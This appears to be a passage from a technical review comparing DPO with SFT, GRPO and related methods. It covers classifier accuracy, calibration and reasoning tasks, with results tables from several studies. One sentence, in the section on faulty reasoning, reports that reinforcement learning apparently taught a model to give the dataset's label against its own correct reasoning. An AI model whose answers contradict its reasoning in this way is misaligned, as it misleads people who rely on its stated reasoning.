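Task difficulty doesn't distinguish the tasks that gained from those that didn't. Annotators often disagree about what counts as extreme speech, yet that task gained nothing. The number of labels doesn't distinguish them either, because both groups include two-label and three-label tasks. The choice of rejected label can't be the main factor, since two-label tasks have only one possible rejected label and their results still differ.

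There is too little evidence to tell whether beta matters. Results changed little across the values tested in the paraphrase sweep, though its loss may have lacked a reference model. Mahajan and Rangaswamy, Iacovides and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues don't state the value they used.

The results fit better with the idea that DPO adds less when SFT has already achieved more. In the infection task, the models had learned nearly everything from SFT. The extreme-speech scores also look close to a limit, because SFT on Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters gave macro F1 scores between 65.6 and 69.5, and a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini reached only 71.7. DPO added nothing in either case. In triage, SFT had hardly changed the models' scores, and DPO raised them by up to 16 points. Similarly, in the paraphrase study, DPO added 0.78 points to the weaker LoRA model and 0.18 to the fully trained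 one. The large gain on financial news also came on the dataset where SFT scored lowest.

However, DPO doesn't always help when SFT does poorly. SFT failed on the sodium task, and DPO did hardly better. MiniCPM-o learned almost nothing from the original emotion data in either stage. Its score rose by more than ten points once the training data included planted errors, and most of the gain came from SFT.

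None of these comparisons covers natural language inference, stance detection or fact verification. A developer who sees DPO beat SFT on a new task of this kind should first check that the SFT loss covers only the label and that longer SFT doesn't close the gap.

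## Measurements of confidence after DPO training

Many systems accept a classifier's confident answers automatically and withhold the rest or pass them to a larger model or a person. Suppose a wrong label costs a clinic ten times as much as having a nurse check the case. Automatic labelling then saves money only when the chance of an error is below 10%, so the clinic should set its threshold at 90% confidence, provided the model is calibrated. The clinic could instead send the least confident 30% of answers to the nurse. This needs only confidence that tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, which AUROC measures.

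Thresholds remove few of the errors that a model makes with high confidence. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Paradox*, using factual questions and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A threshold that kept 97% of the correct answers removed only 4.8% of the errors made with at least 95% confidence.

### Qwen3-4B after SFT, GRPO and DPO

Xie and colleagues made the most direct measurement for label-only answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data in three separate runs of 1,600 steps, using SFT, DPO and GRPO. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. The DPO run used a beta of 0.05, the original Instruct model as the reference model, and a random wrong label as the rejected label.

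BoolQ contains yes/no questions about passages, and AG News contains articles labelled with one of four topics. CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag are multiple-choice tests of common sense, with five and four options respectively.

| Task | Measure | Before training | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Accuracy | 84.40% | 89.33% | 87.74% | 89.17% |
| | ECE | 0.149 | 0.013 | 0.120 | 0.105 |
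| | AUROC | 0.817 | 0.839 | 0.819 | 0.761 |
| CommonsenseQA | Accuracy | 78.21% | 83.54% | 80.18% | 81.82% |
| | ECE | 0.196 | 0.014 | 0.189 | 0.172 |
| | AUROC | 0.803 | 0.847 | 0.786 | 0.803 |
| AG News | Accuracy | 85.63% | 90.42% | 88.80% | 89.53% |
| | ECE | 0.132 | 0.022 | 0.108 | 0.101 |
| | AUROC | 0.750 | 0.842 | 0.700 | 0.751 |
| HellaSwag | Accuracy | 79.64% | 91.34% | 85.42% | 89.35% |
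| | ECE | 0.182 | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| | AUROC | 0.809 | 0.898 | 0.807 | 0.850 |

SFT was the most accurate method on every task, ahead of DPO by 0.2 to 2.0 points. The training settings may explain part of this gap. DPO used batches of 16 preference pairs and SFT used batches of 32 examples, so DPO was trained on half as many examples. It also used half the learning rate.

The difference in calibration is much larger. On BoolQ, the two models were almost equally accurate, but the DPO model's calibration error was eight times that of the SFT model. Xie and colleagues also sorted the answers by confidence and divided them into ten equal groups. These are four of the groups for BoolQ.

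| Group of answers | SFT confidence | SFT accuracy | DPO confidence | DPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident tenth | 60.7% | 58.1% | 96.9% | 58.1% |
| Second tenth | 75.5% | 75.2% | 100.0% | 75.8% |
| Third tenth | 84.9% | 84.4% | 100.0% | 92.1% |
| Most confident tenth | 99.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 95.1% |

About 61% of the DPO model's errors fell in groups whose average confidence rounds to 100%. The clinic's 90% threshold would therefore miss most of them. Sending the least confident 30% of answers to a person instead would catch about 68% of the DPO model's errors and 77% of the SFT model's.

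### What the model had before DPO

Qwen3-4B-Instruct was badly overconfident even before DPO, probably because its developers had finished its training with reinforcement learning. On BoolQ, its confidence averaged over the ten groups was 99.4% before DPO and 99.7% after. The calibration error fell only because accuracy rose from 84.4% to 89.2%. The other three tasks followed the same pattern, with confidence up by 0.8 to 1.5 points and accuracy up by 3.6 to 9.7.

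So most of this overconfidence existed before DPO training, and DPO did not remove it. Starting from the same point, SFT removed it in the same number of steps. On HellaSwag, SFT left the model slightly underconfident, with 87.3% average confidence and 91.3% accuracy.

Xie and colleagues also conclude that DPO weakened the link between confidence and correctness, because average AUROC over their seven tasks fell from 0.806 to 0.785. Nearly all of that fall comes from one task, in which the model judges its own answers to school mathematics problems with a yes or no, and AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. Across the four tasks in the table, AUROC fell on BoolQ, rose on HellaSwag and stayed the same on the other two. The evidence that DPO weakens the link is therefore mixed, though AUROC was higher after SFT than after DPO on all four.

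### Is beta the cause?

Xie and colleagues attribute the results to the two training objectives. SFT fits the distribution of labels in the data, so the model's probabilities come to match how often each label is correct. DPO fits the probability that one response is preferred to another, which constrains only their relative probabilities. In their account, this pushes the model towards overconfidence in the preferred response.

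The second part of this explanation doesn't work for labels. The confidence score is normalised over the permitted labels, so it too depends only on relative probabilities. With two labels, beta at 1 and a reference model that gives both labels equal probability, the DPO loss is the same as cross-entropy, so fitting preferences can't be the problem in itself.

The formula for the label optimum suggests that the overconfidence comes from beta instead. DPO adds the log-odds of the data, divided by beta, to those of the reference model, so a beta of 0.05 multiplies the data's log-odds by 20. With a reference model that gives both labels equal probability, the loss is lowest at 99.97% confidence in a label that is correct for 60% of the items the model can't tell apart, and at 98.2% for a label that is correct for 55% of them.

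The experiment can't confirm this, because confidence was near its maximum from the start. A better test, which none of the studies described here included, would start from a calibrated SFT model and run DPO on label pairs at several values of beta.

Raising beta would probably not have helped Qwen3-4B much. Suppose the reference model gives 99.9% to a label that is correct for 60% of similar items. With beta at 1, the optimal confidence is 99.93%, because a high beta preserves the reference model's overconfidence. With cross-entropy, the optimal confidence is 60% regardless of the starting model.

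### Models that were calibrated before DPO

Studies that began with better-calibrated models give clearer evidence against DPO. In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) followed Mistral 7B through the two stages, SFT and then DPO, that turned it into the chat model Zephyr. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the model's confidence stayed level during SFT and rose sharply during DPO, although the preference data were conversations.

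They also ran a controlled experiment with Llama 7B, which had no preference training. The task was to pick the option that contained a given word, which the model could already do 70% of the time. In one DPO run, the two responses in each pair had the same format but different letters, as in a label-only pair. In another, they had the same letter in different formats, such as "(A)" and "It's (A)". On MMLU, the model trained on formats had calibration close to that of the original model given worked examples. Training on letters caused overconfidence with both DPO and SFT, but more with DPO than with any version of SFT. The main text doesn't give the beta of the DPO runs.

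Training on a trivial task with certain answers therefore changed the model's confidence on hard questions about law or medicine. Developers who train a model on easy labels should also check its confidence on other tasks.

Other work attributes more of the miscalibration to SFT. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning, which is SFT on instructions and answers, significantly damaged calibration, and that longer training made the damage worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then added little further damage. This is compatible with the good result for SFT on Qwen3-4B, because cross-entropy rewards calibration only on items the model hasn't memorised. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared models, tasks, metrics and ways of extracting confidence. They found no consistent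 harm at first, but did find it under stricter conditions.

Huang and colleagues found that calibration and accuracy both worsened with more DPO training. They trained Mistral-7B for ten epochs and tested it on 22,267 factual questions. Its calibration error rose from 0.282 after the first epoch to 0.410 after the tenth, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. The number of wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence rose from 1,630 to a peak of 2,409 at epoch 8.

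### Changing the loss

Their remedy is to cap beta times the margin, so that a pair stops affecting training once it reaches the cap. The cap is at most 3.8 and is lower for prompts on which the reference model is uncertain. After ten epochs, the calibration error was 0.363, accuracy was still 47.6%, and there were 1,480 confident errors, compared with 2,137 for ordinary DPO at the same point.

This ceiling is probably too high for labels. With beta at 0.1, a ceiling of 3.8 allows a margin of 38. Even the lowest ceiling the formula permits, about 1.4, allows a margin of 14, which multiplies the odds of a label by more than a million.

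Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, address the cause more directly. They derive the same optimum for two responses and point out that if 80% of people prefer one response, DPO with beta at 0.1 generates it 99.9999% of the time. The KL penalty does two jobs, keeping the model close to the reference model and keeping its output varied, and beta controls both. Their method, soft preference learning, gives each job its own weight:

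$$-\log \sigma\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Ordinary DPO is the case where $\alpha$ equals $\beta$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.05 lowers the optimal confidence to 68% for the item on which the reference model gives 99.9% to a label that is correct 60% of the time. If $\beta$ is zero, $\alpha$ stays at 1 and there are only two labels, the loss becomes cross-entropy, so the settings that best calibrate a classifier make the method equivalent to SFT.

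Slocum and colleagues tested the method on a Mistral-7B SFT model, using general preference data and a beta of 0.1. DPO made the model less calibrated on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Raising $\alpha$ reduced the calibration error until it was below the SFT model's, with accuracy similar to DPO's.

Soft labels should help less than one might expect, because the optimal margin is still divided by beta. If 80% of votes go to one label and beta is 0.05, the optimal margin is about 28. Calibrated probabilities would therefore require a beta near 1. Nobody appears to have measured the calibration of a classifier trained with DPO on soft labels.

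### Correcting confidence after training

Temperature scaling divides a model's logits by a single number, the temperature, without changing the model's weights. The temperature is chosen to minimise cross-entropy on held-out labelled items. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence but doesn't change which label ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. If DPO reached its optimum on a two-label task, starting from a reference model that gave both labels equal probability, a temperature of $1/\beta$ would recover the true label shares exactly. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the temperature has to be fitted to data.

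*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared temperature scaling with further training for three DPO-trained models. Its training method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), can include an explicit penalty on calibration error. The penalty made little difference, so the paper reports results for plain SFT on the correct letter. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, tested the same models again alongside a new method, CALM. The table gives calibration errors on multiple-choice questions from the same sources as the training questions.

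| Source | Remedy | Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | None | 0.195 | 0.156 | 0.201 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Temperature scaling | 0.113 | 0.067 | 0.080 |
| Xiao and colleagues | CFT | 0.024 | 0.054 | 0.065 |
| Jin and colleagues | Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Jin and colleagues | CFT | 0.241 | 0.237 | 0.245 |
| Jin and colleagues | CALM | 0.175 | 0.086 | 0.253 |

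Temperature scaling worked in both papers. CFT was the best remedy in the first paper but left errors four to ten times as large in the second. The papers differed in training settings and number of training questions, and five passes over 2,000 questions may have been enough for the models to memorise answers. SFT after DPO can evidently restore calibration, but it needs checking on held-out items.

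Label smoothing, which trains on targets slightly below 100%, was less reliable. Xiao and colleagues found that it lowered the error on OLMo-2 from 0.156 to 0.101 but barely changed it on the other two models.

The main weakness of temperature scaling is that a temperature fitted on one kind of data may not suit another. When Jin and colleagues calibrated on general instructions and tested on multiple-choice questions, temperature scaling raised the calibration error of two of their four models, in one case from 0.178 to 0.251. CALM, which rescales the logits during training to spread out the model's predictions, lowered the error on all four but cut Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%.

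Developers of a classifier usually have labelled items from its task, so this weakness matters less than it would for a general chatbot. But He and colleagues found that with only five labelled items per task, ordinary temperature scaling made calibration worse on some tasks. When there are only two labels, a single temperature also cannot improve the ranking of answers by confidence. On BoolQ, it could bring the DPO model's average confidence down to its accuracy, but AUROC would stay at 0.761, compared with 0.839 after SFT.

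## Comparisons with other training methods when reasoning precedes the answer

When answers include reasoning, SFT on correct responses doesn't necessarily make wrong responses less probable, as it does when answers are only labels. When Pang and colleagues ran SFT on a model's own correct solutions to the GSM8K mathematics problems, the log-probability of its wrong solutions rose almost as much as that of the correct ones, probably because the two shared much of their wording and layout. Rejected chains of reasoning therefore give DPO information that SFT lacks, as the tempting wrong diagnoses did in the clinical exam questions.

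However, the gold label confirms only the final answer, and a wrong chain can end in the right letter.

### Correct answers that follow faulty reasoning

The easier an answer is to guess, the more faulty reasoning ends up among the chosen responses. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 70% of attempts and guesses on the rest. With two labels, half the guesses are right, so 100 attempts produce 85 correct answers, of which 15, or 18%, follow worthless reasoning. With four options the share is 10%, and with an open numerical answer it is close to zero. When the chosen response is a lucky guess, training on the pair raises the probability of one bad argument and lowers that of another.

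Checking the reasoning separately seems to help. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *METIS-SPECS*, trained a model that answers questions about images. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether the reasoning in each chosen response agreed with its final answer, and discarded the responses that failed. The finished model averaged 50.0 on five benchmarks, compared with 48.1 when they picked responses at random. In one discarded response, the reasoning correctly arrived at 4, but the final answer was 3, matching the dataset's incorrect label. An earlier stage of reinforcement learning had apparently trained the model to match the label despite its own reasoning.

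### DPO with an SFT loss on the chosen solution

Pang and colleagues started from Llama-2-70B-Chat and paired its correct solutions with its wrong ones. They added an SFT loss on the chosen solution, the NLL term, to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta m) - \frac{\alpha}{T_w} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Here $T_w$ is the number of tokens in the chosen solution, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the NLL term. After trying several values, they set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.1.

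The NLL term is weak at first because it adds only 0.005 to the chosen side for a 200-token solution, while DPO's gradient factor, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, starts at 0.05. DPO's factor falls to 0.005 once the margin reaches about 29. From then on, the gradient raising the chosen solution's probability has at least twice the weight of the gradient lowering the rejected solution's, which makes it much harder for the chosen solution to lose probability.

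For a one-token label, the same NLL term has a weight of 1, which is 20 times DPO's initial factor. With these settings, training on label-only answers with the combined loss would be close to plain SFT.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tests. ARC-Challenge has science exam questions, usually with four options, and MATH has competition problems. The SFT row shows results from training on the same chosen solutions that DPO uses.

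| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with NLL term, round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | | |

On the two mathematics tests, DPO without the NLL term did worse than SFT. Adding the term raised the GSM8K score by 11.3 points. Running SFT before DPO didn't have the same effect, so the term is needed during DPO itself. Without the term, the log-probability of the chosen GSM8K solutions fell during training, which is another case of likelihood displacement.

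On ARC-Challenge, the test closest to classification, plain DPO beat SFT by 3.0 points, or about 35 of the 1,172 questions. Adding the NLL term gained another 2.0 points. The term may matter less here because the chosen solutions didn't lose probability even without it. Pang and colleagues had expected lucky guesses to add noise to the ARC pairs, and they conclude that the method is robust to that noise. Their evidence is the accuracy of the final answer letters, so the model may still have learned some bad arguments.

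They also doubt whether the NLL term is needed when the pairs come from other models. They tested only their own pairs, whose responses already had fairly high probability under the model.

### Repeated rounds

After each round, Pang and colleagues sampled new solutions from the trained model, built new pairs, and used that model as the starting point and reference model for the next round. A second round with new pairs helped more than doubling the number of pairs in the first round, reaching 78.0% on GSM8K compared with 74.8%.

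Fewer pairs are available as the model makes fewer mistakes. On ARC, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000. At 20 pairs per question, the last round used only about 250 of the 7,700 training questions. In the later rounds, the researchers raised the sampling temperature to obtain more wrong answers.

The comparison with SFT is fair only for the first round, because Pang and colleagues ran one round of SFT on the model's own solutions and never repeated it with fresh samples. On GSM8K, DPO with the NLL term scored 7.9 points higher than SFT in that round, and the gap was the same when both methods had twice the data. It is unknown how much of DPO's improvement in later rounds SFT could have matched.

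Part of the gain also comes from making the model more consistent. The untrained model scores 82.9% on ARC when its most common answer out of 32 is used for each question, about the same as a single answer after plain DPO. After the third round, a single answer scores 86.7%, higher than the untrained model scores with voting.

### Rejected steps with random digits

In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) applied preference training to reasoning at about the same time, with a simpler source of wrong answers. They split the human-written GSM8K solutions into steps. The chosen response was the next correct step, and the rejected one was that step with its digits replaced at random. They also tried steps from a weaker model, Llama-7B, and from the model they had already trained with DPO, and randomised the digits in those steps too.

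These are their results for Falcon2-11B, with beta at 0.2 and no NLL term. AQuA contains algebra questions with five options.

| Training | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 31.5 | 76.1 |
| SFT | 55.4 | 30.7 | 75.6 |
| SFT, then DPO with random digits | 58.9 | 35.0 | 76.0 |
| SFT, then DPO with Llama-7B steps | 56.1 | 30.7 | 77.1 |
| SFT, then DPO with the trained model's steps | 55.7 | 33.5 | 76.3 |

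Changing digits at random gave the best mathematics scores but had almost no effect on ARC. This method has the advantage of showing exactly where the error is, whereas a pair of full solutions shows only that one of them contains an error. The risk of likelihood displacement is probably small, because a single step can contain only a few shared words after the changed digits.

This method has no obvious counterpart for reasoning without numbers. For the soccer item, for example, someone would have to insert a false statement into the argument and check that it was false. The gain on AQuA is also only about 11 of 254 questions, and Lahlou and colleagues did not include a control model that continued SFT.

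### Pairs written by a stronger model

The clearest failure of DPO on reasoned answers comes from questions about cause and effect. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) built CauGym, a dataset in which each answer is yes or no plus a probability to four decimal places, and both parts must be correct. They first gave a 14-billion-parameter model a short round of SFT, the cold start, which raised its score from 27.2% to 51.0%. They then compared several methods on 3,500 questions.

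The first column of results below covers the standard test. The second covers questions that the model can solve only by adjusting for a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. The last covers questions that lack necessary information, where the model should point this out. KTO is a relative of DPO that trains on single responses marked good or bad.

| Training after the cold start | Standard | Confounder | Missing information |
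|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 39.2 | 51.9 |
| DPO | 52.4 | 39.0 | 55.3 |
| KTO | 57.4 | 38.2 | 56.6 |
| SFT | 70.2 | 53.9 | 54.4 |
| PPO | 92.1 | 80.8 | 78.2 |
| GRPO | 93.5 | 86.5 | 86.5 |

DPO gained 1.4 points on the standard test and SFT gained 19.2. SFT also beat DPO on all four other models the researchers trained. For Mistral-7B, DPO lowered the score from 15.1% to 6.7%, while SFT raised it to 41.1%. DPO seems to have done better on the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the main model, where scores roughly doubled. But the cold start alone nearly doubled the score of the 14-billion-parameter version, so those gains may not come from DPO.

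The preference pairs may explain much of the result. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, wrote both responses in each pair. For the chosen response, Chen and colleagues gave it a worked solution to rephrase. For the rejected one, it solved the question without help, and they kept a response with a wrong answer. If it always answered correctly, they used a response that was wordy, skipped important steps or departed from the standard solution. In those pairs, DPO lowers the probability of a response with a correct answer.

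The paper doesn't give the share of such pairs, but it could be large, since DeepSeek-R1 scores 57.0% on the standard test. If these pairs were the main problem, DPO should do worst on the question types that DeepSeek-R1 usually answers correctly. DPO's average change from the cold start was +1.1 points on the three types where DeepSeek-R1 scores at least 74%, and +1.8 points on the other four. This rough check suggests that correct rejected responses explain only a small part of the failure.

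A likelier cause is that the chosen and rejected responses differ in style. The chosen responses follow a prepared solution, while the rejected ones search for their own, so the model can widen the margin by preferring the tidier style without learning to solve the questions. SFT on the same kind of chosen responses gained 19 points, which suggests they were useful training data. The DPO run did not include an NLL term, which would have trained the model directly on the chosen responses.

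Some labels may be wrong too. In the paper's example question, the chance of an outcome is 43.6% when traffic congestion is low and 5.1% when it is high. The question is whether high congestion would have made the outcome more likely in the low-congestion group. By these numbers the answer is no, but the gold answer is yes. If other questions of this type have the same flaw, some rejected responses were right, and part of the improvement from training is learning the dataset's convention. OpenAI's o3 scored 30% on this type, while the GRPO model scored 90%.

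The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using plain DPO on teacher-written pairs of this kind, but much weaker evidence about pairs that contain the model's own mistakes.

### A control with more SFT

*Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the control that the clinical and video studies lacked, in which SFT continues in place of DPO. The models translate a problem into a formal program, run it in the logic solver Z3, revise it if necessary, and then answer. One training set, FOLIO, resembles natural language inference because the model has to decide whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain given some premises.

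A teacher model, DeepSeek-v4 Flash, wrote the training examples. Chosen examples needed a correct answer and a meaningful formal program that the solver could run. Most rejected examples were failures, but some reached the correct answer with weak formal support. Ganguly and colleagues thus judged the reasoning as well as the answer, although their automatic checks can't guarantee that a program captures the problem's meaning.

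The control experiment used a 4-billion-parameter model and 1,000 problems from five difficult benchmarks, with four attempts per problem. The extra SFT used the same amount of computation as DPO.

| Training | Average accuracy | At least one attempt correct | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5 | 71.5 | 40.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 71.8 | 43.9 |
| SFT, then more SFT | 59.1 | 70.0 | 44.0 |
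| SFT on final answers only | 40.7 | 65.4 | 12.6 |

DPO raised average accuracy by 1.8 points. More SFT produced a third of that gain and the full improvement in consistency, measured by the share of problems with four correct attempts. DPO therefore keeps a 1.2-point advantage in average accuracy, but the paper gives no confidence interval for it.

The clinical study ran SFT until the validation error levelled off, but more SFT might still have helped. Ganguly and colleagues' SFT loss had also levelled off, yet further SFT raised the share of problems with four correct attempts by 3.1 points.

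Across all 37 benchmarks, average accuracy was 0.5 to 1.0 points higher with DPO than with SFT at three model sizes. These comparisons did not include a control model given additional SFT. DPO also made the 4-billion-parameter model's attempts about 7% shorter, which reduces running costs even if accuracy stays the same.

### Judges that write a critique before the verdict

A judge model reads a question and two responses, writes a critique, and ends with A or B. This verdict is a two-class label, so random guessing is right half the time. In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore showed the judge each pair of responses in both orders and counted a judgement as correct only if both verdicts were right, which lowers the expected score for independent random guesses to 25%.

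The starting model was CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, and the training data were about 10,000 pairs of responses to logic and mathematics questions. For SFT and DPO, Llama-3.1-70B wrote 20 critiques of each pair. A critique with the correct verdict was the chosen response, and one with the wrong verdict was the rejected response. If all 20 critiques had the same verdict, the training example contained only the verdict. The DPO run used a beta of 0.1 and an added SFT loss.

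| Training | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 37.7 |
| SFT | 42.9 | 33.0 |
| DPO with SFT loss | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| GRPO | 52.0 | 41.3 |
| EIS-GRPO | 56.9 | 45.0 |

DPO did better than SFT on both tests but hardly changed the original judge's accuracy. After DPO, the judge got 9 fewer of JudgeBench's 350 items right and 17 more of ReasoningJudgeBench's 1,483. Xu and colleagues suggest that the teacher's critiques held back both methods because they differ from what the judge would write itself and limit it to the teacher's ability. SFT may have suffered more because its learning rate was 20 times as high as DPO's, which probably pulled the judge further towards the teacher's writing.

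Xu and colleagues' method, EIS-GRPO, samples 16 critiques for each order of the two responses and compares rewards within and across orders. This trains the judge to treat both orders as the same problem. After training, the judge gave the same verdict in both orders on 81% of JudgeBench items, up from 69%.

Preference training can still be part of how a strong judge is trained. EvalPlanner, a 70-billion-parameter model that Xu and colleagues list among the judges trained this way, scored 56.6 on JudgeBench. Another 70-billion-parameter judge on their list scored 48.6. Neither score comes with a matching SFT run, so the scores don't show what DPO contributed.

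### Familiar and unfamiliar formats

*METIS-SPECS* offers some support for the claim that DPO generalises better than SFT, but only in a narrow sense. In each of its preference pairs, both responses have the correct final answer, but only the chosen one puts the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. It tested generalisation by comparing prompts that asked for the same tags as in training with prompts that asked for tags with different names.

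SFT learned the familiar format fastest. DPO learned it more slowly but did better on the unfamiliar one. Chen and colleagues combined the gains on the familiar test ($G_f$) and the unfamiliar test ($G_u$) into one score that leans towards the smaller gain and gives the unfamiliar test more weight:

$$\Gamma = \frac{5\, G_f\, G_u}{4 G_f + G_u}$$

A method scores 2.4 if it gains 10 points on the familiar test and 2 on the unfamiliar one, and 6 if it gains 6 points on both. DPO with an added SFT loss had the highest score. The implicit reward of the chosen response rose during training with the SFT loss, whereas the implicit rewards of both the chosen and rejected responses fell without it.

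This suggests that a classifier trained with DPO might cope better than one trained with SFT if the required answer format changed after training. Only the tags changed, so the result isn't evidence of better reasoning on new kinds of problem.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model on pairs that differed in both correctness and format. Before reinforcement learning, it averaged 47.7 on the five benchmarks, compared with 47.3 for the model trained on pairs that differed only in format, so wrong answers in the rejected responses made little difference to the DPO stage in this study. After reinforcement learning, the format-only model scored higher, at 50.0 compared with 48.7.

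### Online reinforcement learning

GRPO did much better than DPO on the causal questions and clearly better on the judging tests. With label-only answers, GRPO had done worse than SFT on all four tasks that Xie and colleagues used to measure confidence. Reinforcement learning can improve the reasoning as well as the final label, which may be why it helps more when the model writes out its reasoning.

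In the CauGym runs, GRPO and PPO were given no written reasoning, and their reward depended only on the final answer and the format. Judging by the final answer therefore does not explain DPO's weaker results, at least on questions whose answer is a four-decimal number, which a model can hardly guess.

The methods also differ in where the wrong answers come from. GRPO samples from the current model throughout training, so it trains on mistakes the model still makes. A fixed set of DPO pairs may contain mistakes that the model has stopped making or, in teacher-written pairs, never made. Repeated rounds of DPO fall between the two because they draw new samples every few thousand steps. None of these studies compared repeated rounds of DPO with GRPO on the same questions, so it isn't clear how much of GRPO's lead comes from fresh samples.

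Compute is a smaller obstacle to GRPO than one might expect. For each judging example, Xu and colleagues sampled 32 critiques from a 7-billion-parameter model for GRPO, whereas they had sampled 20 from a model ten times as large to build their DPO pairs.

DPO can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. In *METIS-SPECS*, models trained with DPO before GRPO averaged 50.0, while those trained first with SFT on the chosen responses averaged 47.7.

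### What the successful runs share

Pang and colleagues got the best DPO results, using the model's own mistakes, an added SFT loss and repeated rounds. The next table compares first-round results across experiments. For the five difficult benchmarks, the SFT figure comes from the control that received more SFT.

| Test and trained model | Source of rejected responses | SFT loss added | SFT | DPO |
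|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-2-70B | Same model | No | 65.2 | 61.8 |
| GSM8K, Llama-2-70B | Same model | Yes | 65.2 | 73.1 |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama-2-70B | Same model | No | 79.8 | 82.8 |
| ARC-Challenge, Llama-2-70B | Same model | Yes | 79.8 | 84.8 |
| GSM8K, Falcon2-11B | Random digits | No | 55.4 | 58.9 |
| Causal questions, 14B | Teacher | No | 70.2 | 52.4 |
| Five difficult benchmarks, 4B | Teacher | No | 59.1 | 60.3 |
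| ReasoningJudgeBench, 7B | Teacher | Yes | 33.0 | 38.8 |

The evidence for the SFT loss is the most direct, because Pang and colleagues trained on the same pairs with and without it, and it helped on all three tests. The loss isn't always necessary, since the Falcon model improved without it, and the judge's results show that it isn't enough to make up for poor pairs.

The evidence for using the model's own responses is weaker. In *METIS-SPECS*, Chen and colleagues changed only the source of the chosen responses and measured the average score over five benchmarks.

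| Author of the chosen responses | After DPO | After DPO and GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| The original 7B model | 45.1 | 48.8 |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 47.3 | 50.0 |
| A 72B model of the same family | 44.9 | 49.0 |
| A 32B model of the same family | 42.9 | 46.4 |

They conclude that a model learns more from its own responses than from a teacher's. But the best responses came from a version that reinforcement learning had already improved, which answered 53% of the training questions correctly, compared with 30% for the original. The original model's own responses worked about as well as those of the 72-billion-parameter teacher. In the Falcon results, random digits did better than the trained model's steps on both mathematics tests, which also counts against a general rule.

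The evidence for repeated training rounds is the most limited, since only Pang and colleagues ran more than two. On ARC-Challenge, their second and third rounds added 1.4 and 0.5 points, or about 16 and 6 more correct answers. A developer with a multiple-choice task could expect most of the benefit from the first round, and should compare the result with SFT on the model's own correct answers before running more rounds.

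## Tests of modified losses

Researchers have proposed dozens of replacements for the DPO loss, many of them to stop correct responses from losing probability. A loss can do this, as measured by log-probabilities on preference data, without helping the model classify more new items correctly. Of three recent losses, there is evidence only that DPO-Shift and SquaredPO help preserve the probability of correct responses. Bounded DPO has some evidence of improving accuracy as well, but on school mathematics rather than classification.

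### Less weight on the rejected response

*DPO-Shift* multiplies the implicit reward of the rejected response by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Shift}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y_w) - f\,\ell(y_l)]\big)$$

When the two responses are similar, a weaker push against the rejected one should do less damage to the chosen one. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are again the gradients of the two log-probabilities, the direction of each step changes from $g_w - g_l$ to

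$$g_w - f g_l = (1-f)\,g_w + f\,(g_w - g_l)$$

This is a mixture of an SFT step and a DPO step. Both parts fade as the loss falls, unlike an added NLL term.

Compared with one small DPO step, a step with the modified loss changes the chosen response's log-probability by an extra amount proportional to $g_w \cdot g_l$, and the margin by an extra amount proportional to $g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$. With Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, the first quantity was positive for 71.4% of pairs and the second was negative for 81.7%. The modified loss therefore leaves most chosen responses with a higher probability than DPO does, but most margins grow more slowly.

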